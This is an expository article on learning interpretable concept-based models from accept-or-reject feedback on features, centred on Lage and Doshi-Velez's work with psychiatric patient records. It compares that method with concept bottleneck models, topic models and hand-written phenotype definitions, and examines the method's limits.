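# Learning interpretable concepts from user accept or reject feedback on features

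## Concept-based models and features that are hard to reason with

Concept-based models are machine-learning models that translate the input into a few categories people already use, then predict from those categories alone. Medicine is a typical use for them. A hospital database stores a patient as a long list of codes, such as those for a diagnosis of generalised anxiety, a prescription of lorazepam (a sedative given for anxiety), or a visit to the emergency department. Psychiatrists think in terms of conditions like anxiety or poor sleep, so a prediction explained by several hundred weighted codes is hard for them to check against their own understanding of the patient.

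In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) study a real instance of this problem, using data on 9,802 patients with depression from two New England hospitals. They predict whether a doctor will prescribe an atypical antipsychotic, such as quetiapine, within a year of the patient's first antidepressant. Each patient is described by 989 raw features. These are count data, recording how often each diagnosis, procedure or medication code appears in the patient's record over the two years before that antidepressant. Lage and Doshi-Velez had already dropped every code that occurs in fewer than 1% of patients.

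A standard model for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function σ that turns any number into a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

People often call this model interpretable because anyone can read its weights, which is fair with three features but not with 989. The list is too long, and the weights of codes that occur in the same patients depend on each other. If doctors record generalised anxiety and prescribe lorazepam for largely the same people, fitting can put nearly all the weight on one of the two codes and leave the other close to zero. If lorazepam's weight is the one near zero, a reader could wrongly conclude that lorazepam has no bearing on the outcome.

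A two-stage model places concepts between the raw features and the predicted outcome. A concept is a category that people already use in a domain, such as anxiety, which the model marks as present (1) or absent (0) in each case. The concept definition, g, computes the concepts from the raw features, x, and the prediction rule, f, predicts the outcome from the concepts, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

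*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a small model from an interview with a practising psychiatrist. Its anxiety concept groups two diagnosis codes and three drugs, including lorazepam, and applies to a patient with enough of these codes on record. The model predicts antipsychotic prescriptions using a logistic regression with three weights, few enough for a psychiatrist to dispute: 0.704 for insomnia, 0.589 for anxiety and −0.231 for overweight. A weight w multiplies the predicted odds of a prescription by e^w, so anxiety multiplies them by about 1.8, insomnia doubles them, and overweight cuts them by about a fifth.

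However, reading f alone is safe only if "anxiety" in the model covers roughly the patients whom the psychiatrist would call anxious. Lage and Doshi-Velez base their method on the idea that a user can interpret the whole model by inspecting f if the concept definitions match the user's own concepts. To get such a match, their program builds each concept by proposing one raw feature at a time, which the user accepts or rejects.

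### Concept bottleneck models

The best-known two-stage models learn their concepts from a different kind of human input. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea, which researchers had used to recognise faces and animals around 2009, before neural networks that go straight from input to output became more accurate. In the paper's main example, the model predicts ten concepts from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. A second example identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

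Predicting through concepts reduced accuracy little, if at all. On the x-rays, the typical error (the root mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 3) was 0.418 for the better bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs and an ordinary network 17.5%. A user can also correct a single concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can switch that concept off and the prediction changes accordingly. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts per x-ray with the true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the data set's labels, so the experiment did not test whether a busy radiologist would supply them.

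Koh and colleagues train on triples of input, concepts and outcome, so somebody must already have labelled each training case with whether each concept applies. They acknowledge this drawback. The extra work may be modest for x-rays that radiologists grade anyway, but it is heavy for patient records, because deciding whether a patient had anxiety means reading the chart. Fully labelling the 9,802 psychiatric patients for four concepts would take 39,208 judgements. Pairing those concepts with the 989 codes gives only 3,956 pairs to judge, and judging a pair doesn't require reading a chart. Lage and Doshi-Velez also object that the step from input to concepts in a bottleneck model is itself a black box, so a user cannot see how the network computes "anxiety".

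*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 works on concept-based models, over 80% of them on images alone, and describes a shift from human labels towards concepts supplied by language and vision-language models. But *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on synthetic test data, models with such machine-made concepts generally became less accurate when someone corrected the concepts to their true values. Little of the research in this field deals with tables of counts, the form the psychiatric data takes.

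### What makes a feature interpretable

Lage and Doshi-Velez offer their method for domains with "uninterpretable features", but papers often leave such terms undefined. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, searched 19 leading conferences and journals for machine-learning papers since 2015 that mention interpretable features or an equivalent term. Of the 106 papers they found, only 30 gave any definition or measure, even a brief one for the case at hand. Seven of the 30 counted a feature as interpretable if a person had selected or engineered it, or if it resembled a feature that a person had selected or engineered. Only one paper measured interpretability by asking users.

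Zytek and colleagues had reason to doubt that a feature is interpretable just because a person made it. In a Colorado county, teams of screeners take five to ten minutes to decide whether a report of possible child abuse warrants an investigation, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The score comes from a lasso regression (a linear model whose fitting procedure sets many weights to zero) on 461 hand-made features written in plain English. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners and supervisors there over a year for *Sibyl*. In a final study, 13 of them reviewed cases with a display of how much each feature had raised or lowered the score.

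The features still confused the screeners. "Too many factors listed", one wrote. The model used a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age bands, so the display could show contributions that seemed to contradict each other. Screeners also struggled with wordings such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a child's predicted risk and could not imagine why that would be protective.

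Zytek and colleagues blamed the features for most of the confusion and distrust, more than the type of model or explanation. This was a retrospective judgement, as nobody tested the same model with regrouped features on the screeners. The 2021 study also paired real case descriptions with synthetic feature values to protect privacy, which may have caused some of the oddities. The screeners called the display helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, so they could use a list of fine-grained features even though it annoyed them.

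In response Zytek and colleagues split "interpretable" into separate properties, five of which matter here. A feature is readable if its users can tell what its name refers to. It is human-worded if the name is also the one they would naturally use ("gender: male" rather than "gender is male: TRUE"). It is understandable if it refers to something in the world that they can reason about, which age does and the logarithm of humidity, for most people, does not. It is meaningful if they have reason to believe that it bears on the outcome. And it is an abstract concept if it combines several original columns into a notion from the users' own language, as when a teacher's idea of "participation" in an online course sums up hours of video watched and homework attempted. Their illustration is an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed:

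| Feature | Readable | Human-worded | Understandable | Meaningful | Abstract concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x12 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Colour is blue (true or false) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Normalised horsepower | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Horsepower | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Quality (a composite score) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

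A feature can be understandable without being meaningful, as colour is, or meaningful without being understandable, as normalised horsepower is. The screeners' complaints also involve different properties. The sibling wording is readable but not human-worded, while the missing date of birth is understandable but not meaningful. "Too many factors" fits none of the properties, because it concerns the number of features and not any one of them. The remedy for that complaint is to combine features, and Zytek and colleagues suggest, for instance, adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. They also warn that a developer could hide the effect of race on the prediction by folding race into a broad concept named "socioeconomic factors".

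### Unreadable features and fine-grained features

With these distinctions, we can define an "uninterpretable feature" exactly as a raw feature that its users cannot read, or one that they can read but do not reason with when they think about the problem, which is quite a different obstacle.

The column x12 may predict top speed very well, but no user can say what it refers to. The column rxnorm:6470 looks just as unreadable, but a user can look up the code and find that it stands for lorazepam. A psychiatrist can then read and understand the feature, and has reason to think that it bears on the outcome. By the car table's standards it does as well as horsepower, but it is too specific to match how a psychiatrist reasons. Lage and Doshi-Velez's list of codes for anxiety has eleven entries, five diagnoses and six medications. A psychiatrist who wonders whether a patient will need an antipsychotic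 asks whether the patient is anxious instead of going through these codes one by one.

How coarse a feature should be depends on the user and the task. The same psychiatrist reasons with lorazepam itself when she worries about a drug interaction. Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians on complications after heart surgery and found that a summary such as the mean pulse was often less useful to them than the raw pulse signal.

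Accept or reject feedback can help only with fine-grained features, because the user has to judge whether each feature belongs under a concept such as anxiety. She can do this for lorazepam, but for x12 she could only guess. A guess would add a feature to the concept that no one could later check.

Principal component analysis replaces the columns of a table with a few new ones, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. Zytek and colleagues class these components as unreadable unless they come with an explanation of what they contain. Even with that explanation, users can't give meaningful feedback on them. A component of the psychiatric table might add lorazepam, subtract insulin and give small weights to several hundred other codes, so neither yes nor no would be a right answer to the question about anxiety. A feature's description has to name one thing that the user can place inside or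 outside a category.

A unit inside a neural network, one of the many numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, has no name that explains it, so like x12 it is hard to reason with. People sometimes name a unit by looking at the inputs that make its value high. This can work for images, which a person can take in at a glance. Lage and Doshi-Velez doubt that it works for data that people can't take in that way. A row of 989 counts is one example. A unit may also not correspond to any single concept. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the bird attributes from an ordinary network, using the best weighted combination of its units for each attribute, they got 9% of attribute values wrong, against 3% for a bottleneck model.

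Laboratory values such as blood glucose are harder to handle with accept or reject feedback. Many clinicians reason with the number directly, and for them it is already interpretable. A clinician who thinks in terms of diabetes, however, may find single readings too fine-grained. She can accept glucose as part of the diabetes concept, but her answer does not specify how high a reading must be to count. Codes avoid this problem because they count occurrences. The overweight concept from the psychiatrist's interview includes a glucose feature, but it is a procedure code that counts how often the test was run, whatever the result. A clinician can accept or reject a numerical reading once someone has set a medically sensible threshold, so that the feature becomes "glucose above the diabetic range" and the column again counts occurrences.

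## Concept definitions that a user can check

Lage and Doshi-Velez restrict the concept definition, g, to a form simple enough to check entry by entry, because a spurious correlation hidden in g would mislead anyone who reads the weights in f.

The form is a binary matrix, A, a table of zeros and ones with a row for each raw feature and a column for each concept. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if feature i belongs to concept j and 0 if it does not. In the psychiatric data nearly all the entries are 0. To decide whether concept j applies to a patient, the model adds up the counts of the features that belong to it:

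cⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ 1, and cⱼ = 0 otherwise

Counts are non-negative whole numbers, so the sum reaches 1 as soon as one of these codes occurs. The formula therefore tests only whether any code on the list occurs, and ten lorazepam prescriptions have the same effect as one.

The workshop version, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, also learns a count threshold, t, for each concept. The program tries every whole number from 1 to 20 and keeps the one that gives the highest downstream accuracy (the share of outcomes the whole model predicts correctly). When t is 3, a patient counts as anxious if she has three lorazepam prescriptions, or one each of three different codes.

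The user has no control over this threshold. If the program raises the threshold for anxiety from 1 to 3, patients with only one or two of the listed codes no longer count as having anxiety, even though the list that the user approved stays the same. She can see the threshold, but she may have no opinion on whether anxiety should require one code or three codes in two years. The preprint leaves the threshold out.

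### Origins in medical phenotyping

In research on hospital records, a phenotype definition is a rule for finding patients with a given condition. Experts usually write these rules by hand, often as a threshold on a sum of counts. Lage and Doshi-Velez chose this form because, they argue, clinicians already read and write such rules. The workshop version of their paper quotes as an example the definition of type 2 diabetes by Ritchie and colleagues (2010): "#type 2 diabetes ICD9 code ≥ 1 AND #non-insulin hypoglycemic prescriptions ≥ 1". ICD-9 is a system of diagnosis codes that American hospitals then used for billing, and hypoglycemic drugs lower blood sugar.

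Each half of Ritchie's rule is an "any of these" list, but no single list can express the AND between them. Suppose a patient has one diabetes code and one prescription for a non-insulin drug. A single list includes her only if it contains at least one of those two entries, but then it also includes patients who have that entry without the other, whom Ritchie's rule excludes. A threshold of 2 doesn't help, because two diabetes codes from two visits reach it without any drug prescription.

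The AND matters because diagnosis codes are unreliable on their own. Denny (2012), in *Mining Electronic Health Records in the Genomics Era*, describes how Ritchie's team looked for patients with five diseases among the first 10,000 people in a DNA bank at Vanderbilt University. The team's finished rules combined codes with other evidence, such as drugs and clinical notes. When the team checked the rules against patients' records, at least 97% of the cases were correct for four of the five diseases. Between 56% and 89% of the patients identified by codes alone had the disease according to these rules. The errors included typing mistakes and diagnoses that a specialist later revised.

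Lage and Doshi-Velez's lists also combine diagnoses with drugs, but adding a drug to a list can only bring in more patients, including some who take it for another reason. By contrast, joining the drug to a diagnosis with AND removes patients who have the diagnosis but no treatment to confirm it.

Joining conditions with AND can also exclude patients who have the disease. Denny describes a hypothetical rule that requires both a type 2 diabetes code and an oral drug. It would miss the most severe cases, patients who now take insulin because their disease has progressed so far that oral drugs no longer work. A plain list that includes the diagnosis code would still capture these patients.

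Hand-written definitions are often more elaborate than either example. Brandt, Kho and colleagues analysed 33 published definitions in *Characterizing Variability of EHR-Driven Phenotype Definitions*. In the 2023 journal version, they concluded that the definitions all consist of tabular data and logical expressions but differ considerably in their logical and arithmetic operators. The list is therefore a much simplified form of such definitions, as Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge.

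### One patient in the three-concept model

The model from the interview with a psychiatrist has three lists. The insomnia list contains the diagnosis code "other insomnia" and the drug trazodone. The anxiety list contains two diagnoses (generalised and unspecified anxiety) and three sedatives (lorazepam, clonazepam and alprazolam). The overweight list contains obesity, high blood lipids, a glucose test, two codes for type 2 diabetes and the diabetes drug glyburide.

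A hypothetical patient's record shows one trazodone prescription, two codes for generalised anxiety, one lorazepam prescription and a visit to the emergency department. The model ignores the visit because it is on none of the lists.

| Concept | Listed codes in her record | Sum | Present if sum is at least 1 | Present if sum is greater than 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | trazodone (1) | 1 | yes | no | 0.704 |
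| Anxiety | generalised anxiety (2), lorazepam (1) | 3 | yes | yes | 0.589 |
| Overweight | none | 0 | no | no | −0.231 |

Under the "at least 1" rule, she has insomnia and anxiety, so her score is 0.704 + 0.589 + b = 1.293 + b, where b is a constant. Her predicted odds of an antipsychotic prescription are therefore e^1.293, or about 3.6, times those of a patient with none of the three concepts. The workshop version does not report b, so her predicted probability is unknown. If a patient with none of the concepts had a 40% chance, hers would be about 71%.

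The table has two columns for "present" because the workshop version gives two different thresholds. Its figure of this model shows "sum(Features) > 1" for all three concepts, but its text describes the insomnia concept with "≥ 1". Under the figure's rule, this patient's single trazodone prescription would not count as insomnia, so her score would fall to 0.589 plus b, and the 71% in the example would fall to about 55%.

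The program probably used "at least 1". The main equation also has a "greater than" sign, but the supplement gives a smoothed version of the rule that the program uses when it searches for features. This version is σ(10(s − t + 0.5)), where s is the sum and t is the threshold. With t = 1, it equals 0.993 for a sum of 1 and 0.007 for a sum of 0, so a single code is enough. The preprint also uses "at least 1".

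A psychiatrist can do this calculation by hand and may dislike some of the results. If the patient had a single glucose test on record, the "at least 1" rule would label her overweight, whatever she weighs. Anyone who reads the list can see this, although the interviewed psychiatrist had accepted the entry.

Reading a list helps a user find wrong entries more than missing ones. Lage and Doshi-Velez point out that clinicians easily name a few codes for a condition but struggle to name the many less common codes that are also relevant. A clinician who would not have thought of a code is also unlikely to notice that it is missing.

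A user also can't tell from the list how doctors and hospitals use the codes. In one comparison that Denny reports, procedure codes found only 106 of 174 documented colonoscopies, mostly because the missing ones had taken place at other hospitals. Someone still has to read charts to find out how many anxious patients a list misses.

### What users can verify in other models

Suppose the psychiatrist wants to know why a model labels a patient anxious. If the model defines anxiety by a list of codes, she can look for those codes in the patient's record. A black-box concept detector, such as the neural networks of Koh and colleagues, gives her a number for anxiety but no rule. She can compare that number with some patients' charts to learn how often the detector is right, but she still will not know what it responds to or whether it will work on the next patient.

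The values that such a detector predicts can also carry information beyond the concept that helps predict the outcome. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) examines this problem, which is called leakage. For instance, an anxiety value of 0.83 instead of 0.79 might encode something about the patient's age. A list concept has less room for leakage because it is always 0 or 1 and depends only on codes that the user can read.

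A sparse logistic regression on the raw features is as transparent as a list, since the psychiatrist can see which codes raise or lower the prediction. But fitting keeps whichever codes predict well, so it may keep lorazepam and drop clonazepam, a sedative of the same class. Two equally anxious patients would then get different scores because their doctors prefer different drugs, whereas with the anxiety list, either drug is enough for the concept to apply.

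Topic models define concepts in a form closer to a list. A topic model represents each document, or each patient's record, as a mixture of topics, and each topic gives every word or code a probability. Users usually judge a topic by its most probable words. Lage and Doshi-Velez trained a topic model on Yelp restaurant reviews, using "anchor words" to identify each topic, and reported the top five words for each concept. For pleasant food texture, these were "creamy", "texture", "fruit", "vegas" and "rich". Their own method's list for the same concept was "juicy", "moist" and "creamy". This list has no irrelevant words because their simulated user accepted only words from a list written in advance.

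A reader can spot "vegas" in a topic but can't simply delete it. She also sees only the top of a long ranking of words. A topic's share of a review depends on the review's other words, because the shares must add up to one, so a long passage about parking can reduce the share of the texture topic. Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for reading the topics. *The Revival of the Notes Field* describes work by Pivovarov and colleagues, who learned disease models of this kind from patient records and found little correlation between a standard coherence score and clinicians' judgements.

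More recent methods use neural networks to learn concepts from tabular data. In *TabCBM*, Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues (2023) give what they call the first definition of a high-level concept for tabular data, and build a network that learns such concepts from few or no concept labels. They measure interpretability by whether the network rediscovers concepts already known to be in the data. An expert can also correct a wrongly predicted concept to improve the network's final prediction.

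A user of TabCBM can check whether the network has found the true concepts when those are known. Without labels, she first has to work out what a discovered concept stands for, and a neural network still computes that concept from the columns. XNNTab, a later network described in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, names its learned features automatically, but the user must still check whether each name fits. With a list concept, the user chooses the name at the start, and it can be wrong only if the entries do not match it.

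### Concepts that a list cannot express

Since A has no negative entries, an extra code in a patient's record can switch a concept on but never off, so a concept can't exclude patients who have a particular code. A user can keep type 1 diabetes codes off the type 2 list, but the model then ignores them, and a type 1 patient with one stray type 2 code still counts as having type 2.

Stray codes are a serious problem when a condition is rare. *Development and validation of algorithms to classify type 1 and 2 diabetes* compares rules on 60 people with type 1 diabetes and 10,136 with type 2. The plain list rule, which selects anyone with at least one type 1 code, finds 50 of the 60 but also selects 142 people with type 2, so only 26% of its selections are correct. A rule that compares the number of type 1 and type 2 codes, which a list can't do at any threshold, works better. Requiring at least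 twice as many type 1 codes as type 2 codes finds 47 of the 60 and wrongly selects only 47 people with type 2.

Strict exclusion can miss true cases, however. One widely used rule for type 2 diabetes rejected anyone with even one type 1 code. *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score* removed that condition to find more of the true cases.

The prediction rule, f, can handle some of the exclusion instead. If type 1 and type 2 codes form separate concepts, a negative weight on one can offset a positive weight on the other. But the "type 2" concept still contains people with type 1, and a reader has to consider both weights together to understand what the model does. That undermines the idea of interpreting the model by reading f alone.

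The concepts also can't depend on the order of events, but this limit comes from the features rather than from g. A Cleveland Clinic rule in *Antidiabetic treatment patterns and specialty care utilization* accepts insulin as a sign of type 2 diabetes if a type 2 drug came before it. Ryan's definition of the disease in *Phenotype Submission* counts a drug or a high blood sugar result only if a diagnosis follows within 365 days. The psychiatric data contain counts without dates, so two patients who took the same drugs in opposite orders have identical rows, and even a neural network could not tell them apart.

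A threshold can partly capture degree. Under the "any of these" rule, one lorazepam prescription before a frightening flight and two years of monthly prescriptions both make a patient "anxious". A higher threshold, which hand-written rules often use, would separate them. *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates* (Wandai, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a current public health definition under which diagnosis codes establish diabetes only if they occur on two or more occasions within two years. The workshop version could express that condition with t = 2 if each count is a separate occasion, but the preprint could not.

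Even with a threshold, all listed codes count equally. In the insomnia list, trazodone counts as much as a diagnosis, although doctors also prescribe it for depression. *Impact of Diverse Data Sources on Computational Phenotyping* describes a definition of rheumatoid arthritis that instead gives separate weights to diagnoses, a laboratory test and the number of visits, and then applies a cut-off. Weights can reflect that some evidence is stronger, but a clinician who can say whether lorazepam belongs under anxiety may not know whether its weight should be 0.4 or 0.9.

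A list also cannot mark a case as unknown. According to Denny, phenotype researchers can sort people into definite cases, possible cases, controls and those they exclude because the evidence is insufficient or points to overlapping diagnoses. In a list model, everyone without a listed code gets a 0. Lage and Doshi-Velez removed the recorded gender from the psychiatric data to test a "female" concept built from indirect signs. Their list has 70 codes, including those for pregnancy tests and mammograms. A woman with none of these codes in the two years before her antidepressant gets the same 0 as a man.

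For some of these concepts, experts don't agree on a rule either. *PhenoFit* cites reviews that found 66 algorithms for asthma and 30 for heart failure, and such definitions do not always select equivalent patients. Wandai and colleagues compared two definitions of type 2 diabetes among adults aged 18 to 44 in the Indianapolis area and got rates of 4.1% and 2.4% for 2022, though the two groups of patients also differed somewhat. A user who checks a list therefore compares it with her own understanding of the concept, which a colleague may not share.

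A developer can avoid some of the limits by preparing new columns, such as "type 2 diabetes code and diabetes drug" or "insulin after a type 2 drug", provided the original records include dates. Each column can then be a single entry in the list. But the 989 psychiatric codes form 488,566 pairs, so somebody has to choose which combinations to include. The user's task also becomes harder, because she has to judge whether a combination of codes belongs to the concept.

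## What accepting or rejecting a feature settles

Lage and Doshi-Velez rely on the user's judgement of each entry to keep a concept close to her own understanding of it. They state the task as an optimisation problem, where y is the true outcome:

maximise accuracy(f(g(x)), y)

subject to: f is interpretable, g is interpretable, g is intuitive

Interpretability comes from the choice of form, a short logistic regression for f and lists for g. Intuitiveness depends on how the user understands the domain, which the program cannot learn from any amount of data, so it has to ask her.

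Each question is about one association, the inclusion of one raw feature in one concept's definition. Lage and Doshi-Velez assume that g is intuitive if the user has accepted every association in it, that is, every pair (i, j) for which Aᵢⱼ = 1. In their example, a user would accept the code for generalised anxiety under "anxiety" but reject the code for "other insomnia", even if the insomnia code made the concept a better predictor.

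The algorithm satisfies this constraint at every step. The user chooses a seed feature to start each concept. If she accepts a proposed feature, it joins the list, and if she rejects it, the list stays the same. The constraint holds even before the first proposal, when "anxiety" consists of a single code. It therefore limits what a list may contain but doesn't require anything beyond the seed.

### The argument for reading f alone

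Together with the constraint, Lage and Doshi-Velez's key claim about reading f alone gives an argument in three steps:

1. The user accepted every feature in the concept definition.
2. So the definition matches her own concept.
3. So she can interpret the whole model by reading f alone.

The algorithm guarantees step 1. Step 2 is harder to reach, because a definition matches a concept only if both cover roughly the same patients. Accepting entries can ensure that the patients selected by the anxiety list are anxious, provided that every patient with a lorazepam prescription is anxious, and likewise for every other code on the list. But it can't ensure that the list selects all anxious patients, since some may have none of these codes.

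What an accept or reject settles depends on how the user understands the question. Any one code on a concept's list is enough for the concept to apply, so a user should accept lorazepam for anxiety only if she would call a patient anxious based on lorazepam alone. But Lage and Doshi-Velez describe the question as whether a feature should be "associated with" a concept, and a psychiatrist may well associate lorazepam with anxiety without believing that everyone who takes it is anxious.

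### Missing features

A learned list can contain only correct codes and still lack most of the codes that belong on it. In the preprint's tests on the psychiatric data, a simulated user gives each of four concepts one seed feature and then answers ten proposals for each, so a learned list can have at most 11 entries. The reference lists contain 113 codes in total, with 11 for anxiety, 13 for addiction, 19 for hospital and emergency visits and 70 for "female". Even if the user accepted every proposal, the learned lists would lack at least 69 of these codes, 59 of them from "female".

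A zero in the matrix A can mean that the user rejected the feature or that nobody asked her about it. The four seeds settle 16 entries, because the program assumes that a seed for one concept belongs to none of the others. The user's answers to the 40 proposals settle 40 more. The other 3,900 of the 3,956 entries are zero by default. Most of these are surely right, but the user has not confirmed them.

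The harm from leaving out a code depends on how much the codes overlap. A patient needs only one listed code to be labeled, so the "female" list can lack the code for a cervical smear and still catch a woman who has also had a mammogram. Lage and Doshi-Velez report that the number of positive concept labels in the psychiatric data more than doubled between the seed features and the last proposal. This increase measures how many patients the seed alone misses, but not how many the final lists still miss.

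Omissions are also systematic, because the program searches for features that improve the prediction. On the restaurant reviews, Lage and Doshi-Velez added random words from the reference lists and never reached the accuracy of their own method. They infer that some words belong to a concept but make the prediction worse, and they consider it an advantage that their method avoids such words. Avoiding them helps prediction, but it can distort the weights in f.

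Suppose a psychiatrist would call 400 of 1,000 patients anxious. Of these 400, 200 have code A, and 120 of those with code A receive an antipsychotic. The other 200 have code B, and 80 of those receive the drug. Of the 600 patients who are not anxious, 300 receive it. Anxiety, as the psychiatrist understands it, therefore does not predict whether a patient receives the drug, since half of the anxious patients and half of the others do.

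If the anxiety list contains only code A, the odds of a prescription are 120 to 80 (1.5) for patients with the concept and 380 to 420 (about 0.90) for everyone else. The fitted weight is the logarithm of the ratio of these odds, about 0.51, so anxiety appears to multiply the odds by about 1.7. The program is unlikely to propose code B, because adding it would lower the accuracy from 54% to 50%, and the workshop version withholds proposals that are likely to make the prediction worse. The list matches the psychiatrist's judgment for 800 of the 1,000 patients, but the weight is entirely due to the omission of code B.

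### The drift of "overweight"

In the interview with a psychiatrist in *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, the "overweight" concept started with the code for unspecified obesity. By the end it had five more entries, four of them related to diabetes, so a slim person with type 2 diabetes counts as overweight.

Most of the psychiatrist's decisions were "almost instantaneous", but the psychiatrist noticed that some features were clearly correlated with a concept yet perhaps not "close enough" to it, such as type 2 diabetes for overweight and group psychotherapy for anxiety. Both diabetes codes ended up under overweight, but group psychotherapy did not end up on the anxiety list.

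Lage and Doshi-Velez had also written an "overweight" list for the simulated tests. It has five codes: two for obesity, one for abnormal weight gain and two for nutrition therapy. The only code it shares with the interview list is the seed, unspecified obesity. A simulated user with the written list would have rejected all five features added to the concept in the interview.

Asking about one feature at a time makes such drift easy. Diabetes may look out of place next to obesity alone, but less so once high blood lipids are on the list. The program adds to the drift by favouring features similar to those the user has already accepted. After the psychiatrist accepted high blood lipids, the program suggested pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Pravastatin did not make the final list, so the drift had limits.

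The Overweight concept has a weight of −0.231 in the interview model. The data show only that patients with codes for obesity, blood lipids, diabetes or a glucose test are, as a group, less likely to be prescribed an antipsychotic. Someone who reads only f would conclude that this is true of heavier patients, but the diabetics might account for the whole effect. Atypical antipsychotics can raise both body weight and blood sugar, so doctors have a reason to avoid them in heavier patients and in diabetics, and a single model weight can't separate the effect of obesity from that of diabetes.

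### What a code is called and how doctors use it

A user judges a feature by its name, while the model counts how often it occurs in the records. The name can lead the user to reject a useful feature or accept a useless one. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, asked people which words would help to sort news articles. One participant did not mark "ct" as useful for recognising articles about company earnings, and learned that it stood for cents only by reading the articles.

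The reference list for "female" seems to contain the opposite mistake. Most of its entries concern pregnancy, gynaecology or breast screening, but one is the diagnosis code 721.0, for cervical spondylosis, which is wear of the spine in the neck and also affects men. The word "cervical" probably explains why it is on the list. A simulated user accepts the code whenever the program proposes it, and the test counts that as correct.

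A user who understands a feature's name may still not know how doctors use the code. Every patient in the data has a diagnosis of depression, so some may take trazodone for depression rather than insomnia. Only the charts could show how many patients on trazodone slept badly.

### How much of the argument survives

Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that a user might believe an association is intuitive when it actually makes the definition less representative of her concept. They leave open how often this happens. In the workshop version, they also leave open how to help users balance sensitivity (catching everyone who has the condition) against specificity (leaving out everyone who does not), and suggest coaching users or having the system guide them.

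The best reply to the objection that "overweight" has drifted is that anyone who opens the list can see the drift. A reader who finds diabetes codes there can rename the concept "metabolic problems", which restores the match without losing anything. Perhaps the psychiatrist, thinking of antipsychotics, grouped obesity with diabetes because both call for the same caution, in which case only the name was wrong. But a colleague who sees "overweight" next to a weight in f would still misunderstand the concept.

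One possible reply is that missing features may shrink a concept's weight towards zero without changing its sign. This happens if the anxious patients whom the list misses are similar to those it catches, because the missed patients then dilute the comparison group. A reader would underestimate the effect of anxiety but get its direction right. The reply fails when whether a code is missing depends on how predictive it is, as in the example with codes A and B.

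The step from 2 to 3 has its own weakness, even when every list is perfect. Anxious people often sleep badly, so the weight for anxiety describes the difference anxiety makes among patients who match on insomnia. Lage and Doshi-Velez expect this to be less of a problem with concepts than with raw codes, because a user is likely to choose concepts that represent distinct ideas. To learn why the model calls a particular patient anxious, a psychiatrist still has to look at g.

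A user can still interpret the model by reading f together with the lists, which is a more modest claim but a useful one. In the workshop version's tests on the psychiatric data, the lists for seven concepts contained 27 codes in total on average. A psychiatrist can read 27 codes and seven weights in a few minutes, but she couldn't read 989 codes that quickly.

### Questions that look alike

Researchers have asked users several other questions about features and concepts. They are easy to confuse with accept or reject feedback, but the answers have different effects:

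| Question to the user | Example | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this feature belong to the concept? | Lorazepam under anxiety | Settles one entry of A, for all patients |
| Does the concept apply to this case? | Whether one patient is anxious | Adds one labelled case from which to learn the concept |
| Does this feature help predict the outcome? | "Car" for telling car posts from motorcycle posts | Gives the feature more influence on the prediction |
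| Which outcome does this feature suggest? | "Puck" suggests hockey | Pulls predictions for texts with that word towards hockey |
| Can this word anchor the topic? | "Creamy" for food texture | Reshapes the topics around the word |
| Is the concept's value right in this case? | A bone spur that is a flaw in the x-ray | Changes one prediction and leaves the model as it was |

Raghavan and colleagues asked about relevance to the outcome. One of their participants had no background in finance and often confused articles on earnings with articles on acquisitions, but she was good at picking out useful words. They explain that she only had to decide whether "shares" was likely to separate the two groups of articles, not whether it was relevant to earnings. Their program multiplies the counts of the chosen words by ten before fitting the classifier, which gives these words more influence.

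A psychiatrist could judge a code relevant to a prediction but reject it as part of a concept. For example, "other insomnia" helps to predict antipsychotic prescriptions, since insomnia has the largest weight in the interview model, but it does not belong under anxiety. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite Raghavan and colleagues as evidence that people judge features much faster than whole cases. That evidence is about judging relevance, and judging whether a code is "close enough" to a concept may take more thought.

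In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum asked people to link a word to an outcome or discard it. Someone who links "puck" to hockey gives the program a target, for example that about 90% of the texts containing "puck" should be about hockey. Training penalises the model for deviating from that target. The answer can also affect words that nobody has judged. If "goal" often occurs with "puck", the model can meet the target partly by giving "goal" a higher weight. An accepted association is stricter and narrower, because it puts one feature on one list and changes no other entry.

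An anchor word for a topic has a non-zero probability in that topic and in no other, which is a stronger condition than belonging to a concept. Lorazepam could not anchor both an anxiety topic and an insomnia topic, but a user of Lage and Doshi-Velez's method can accept it under both concepts, as long as it was not a seed for either.

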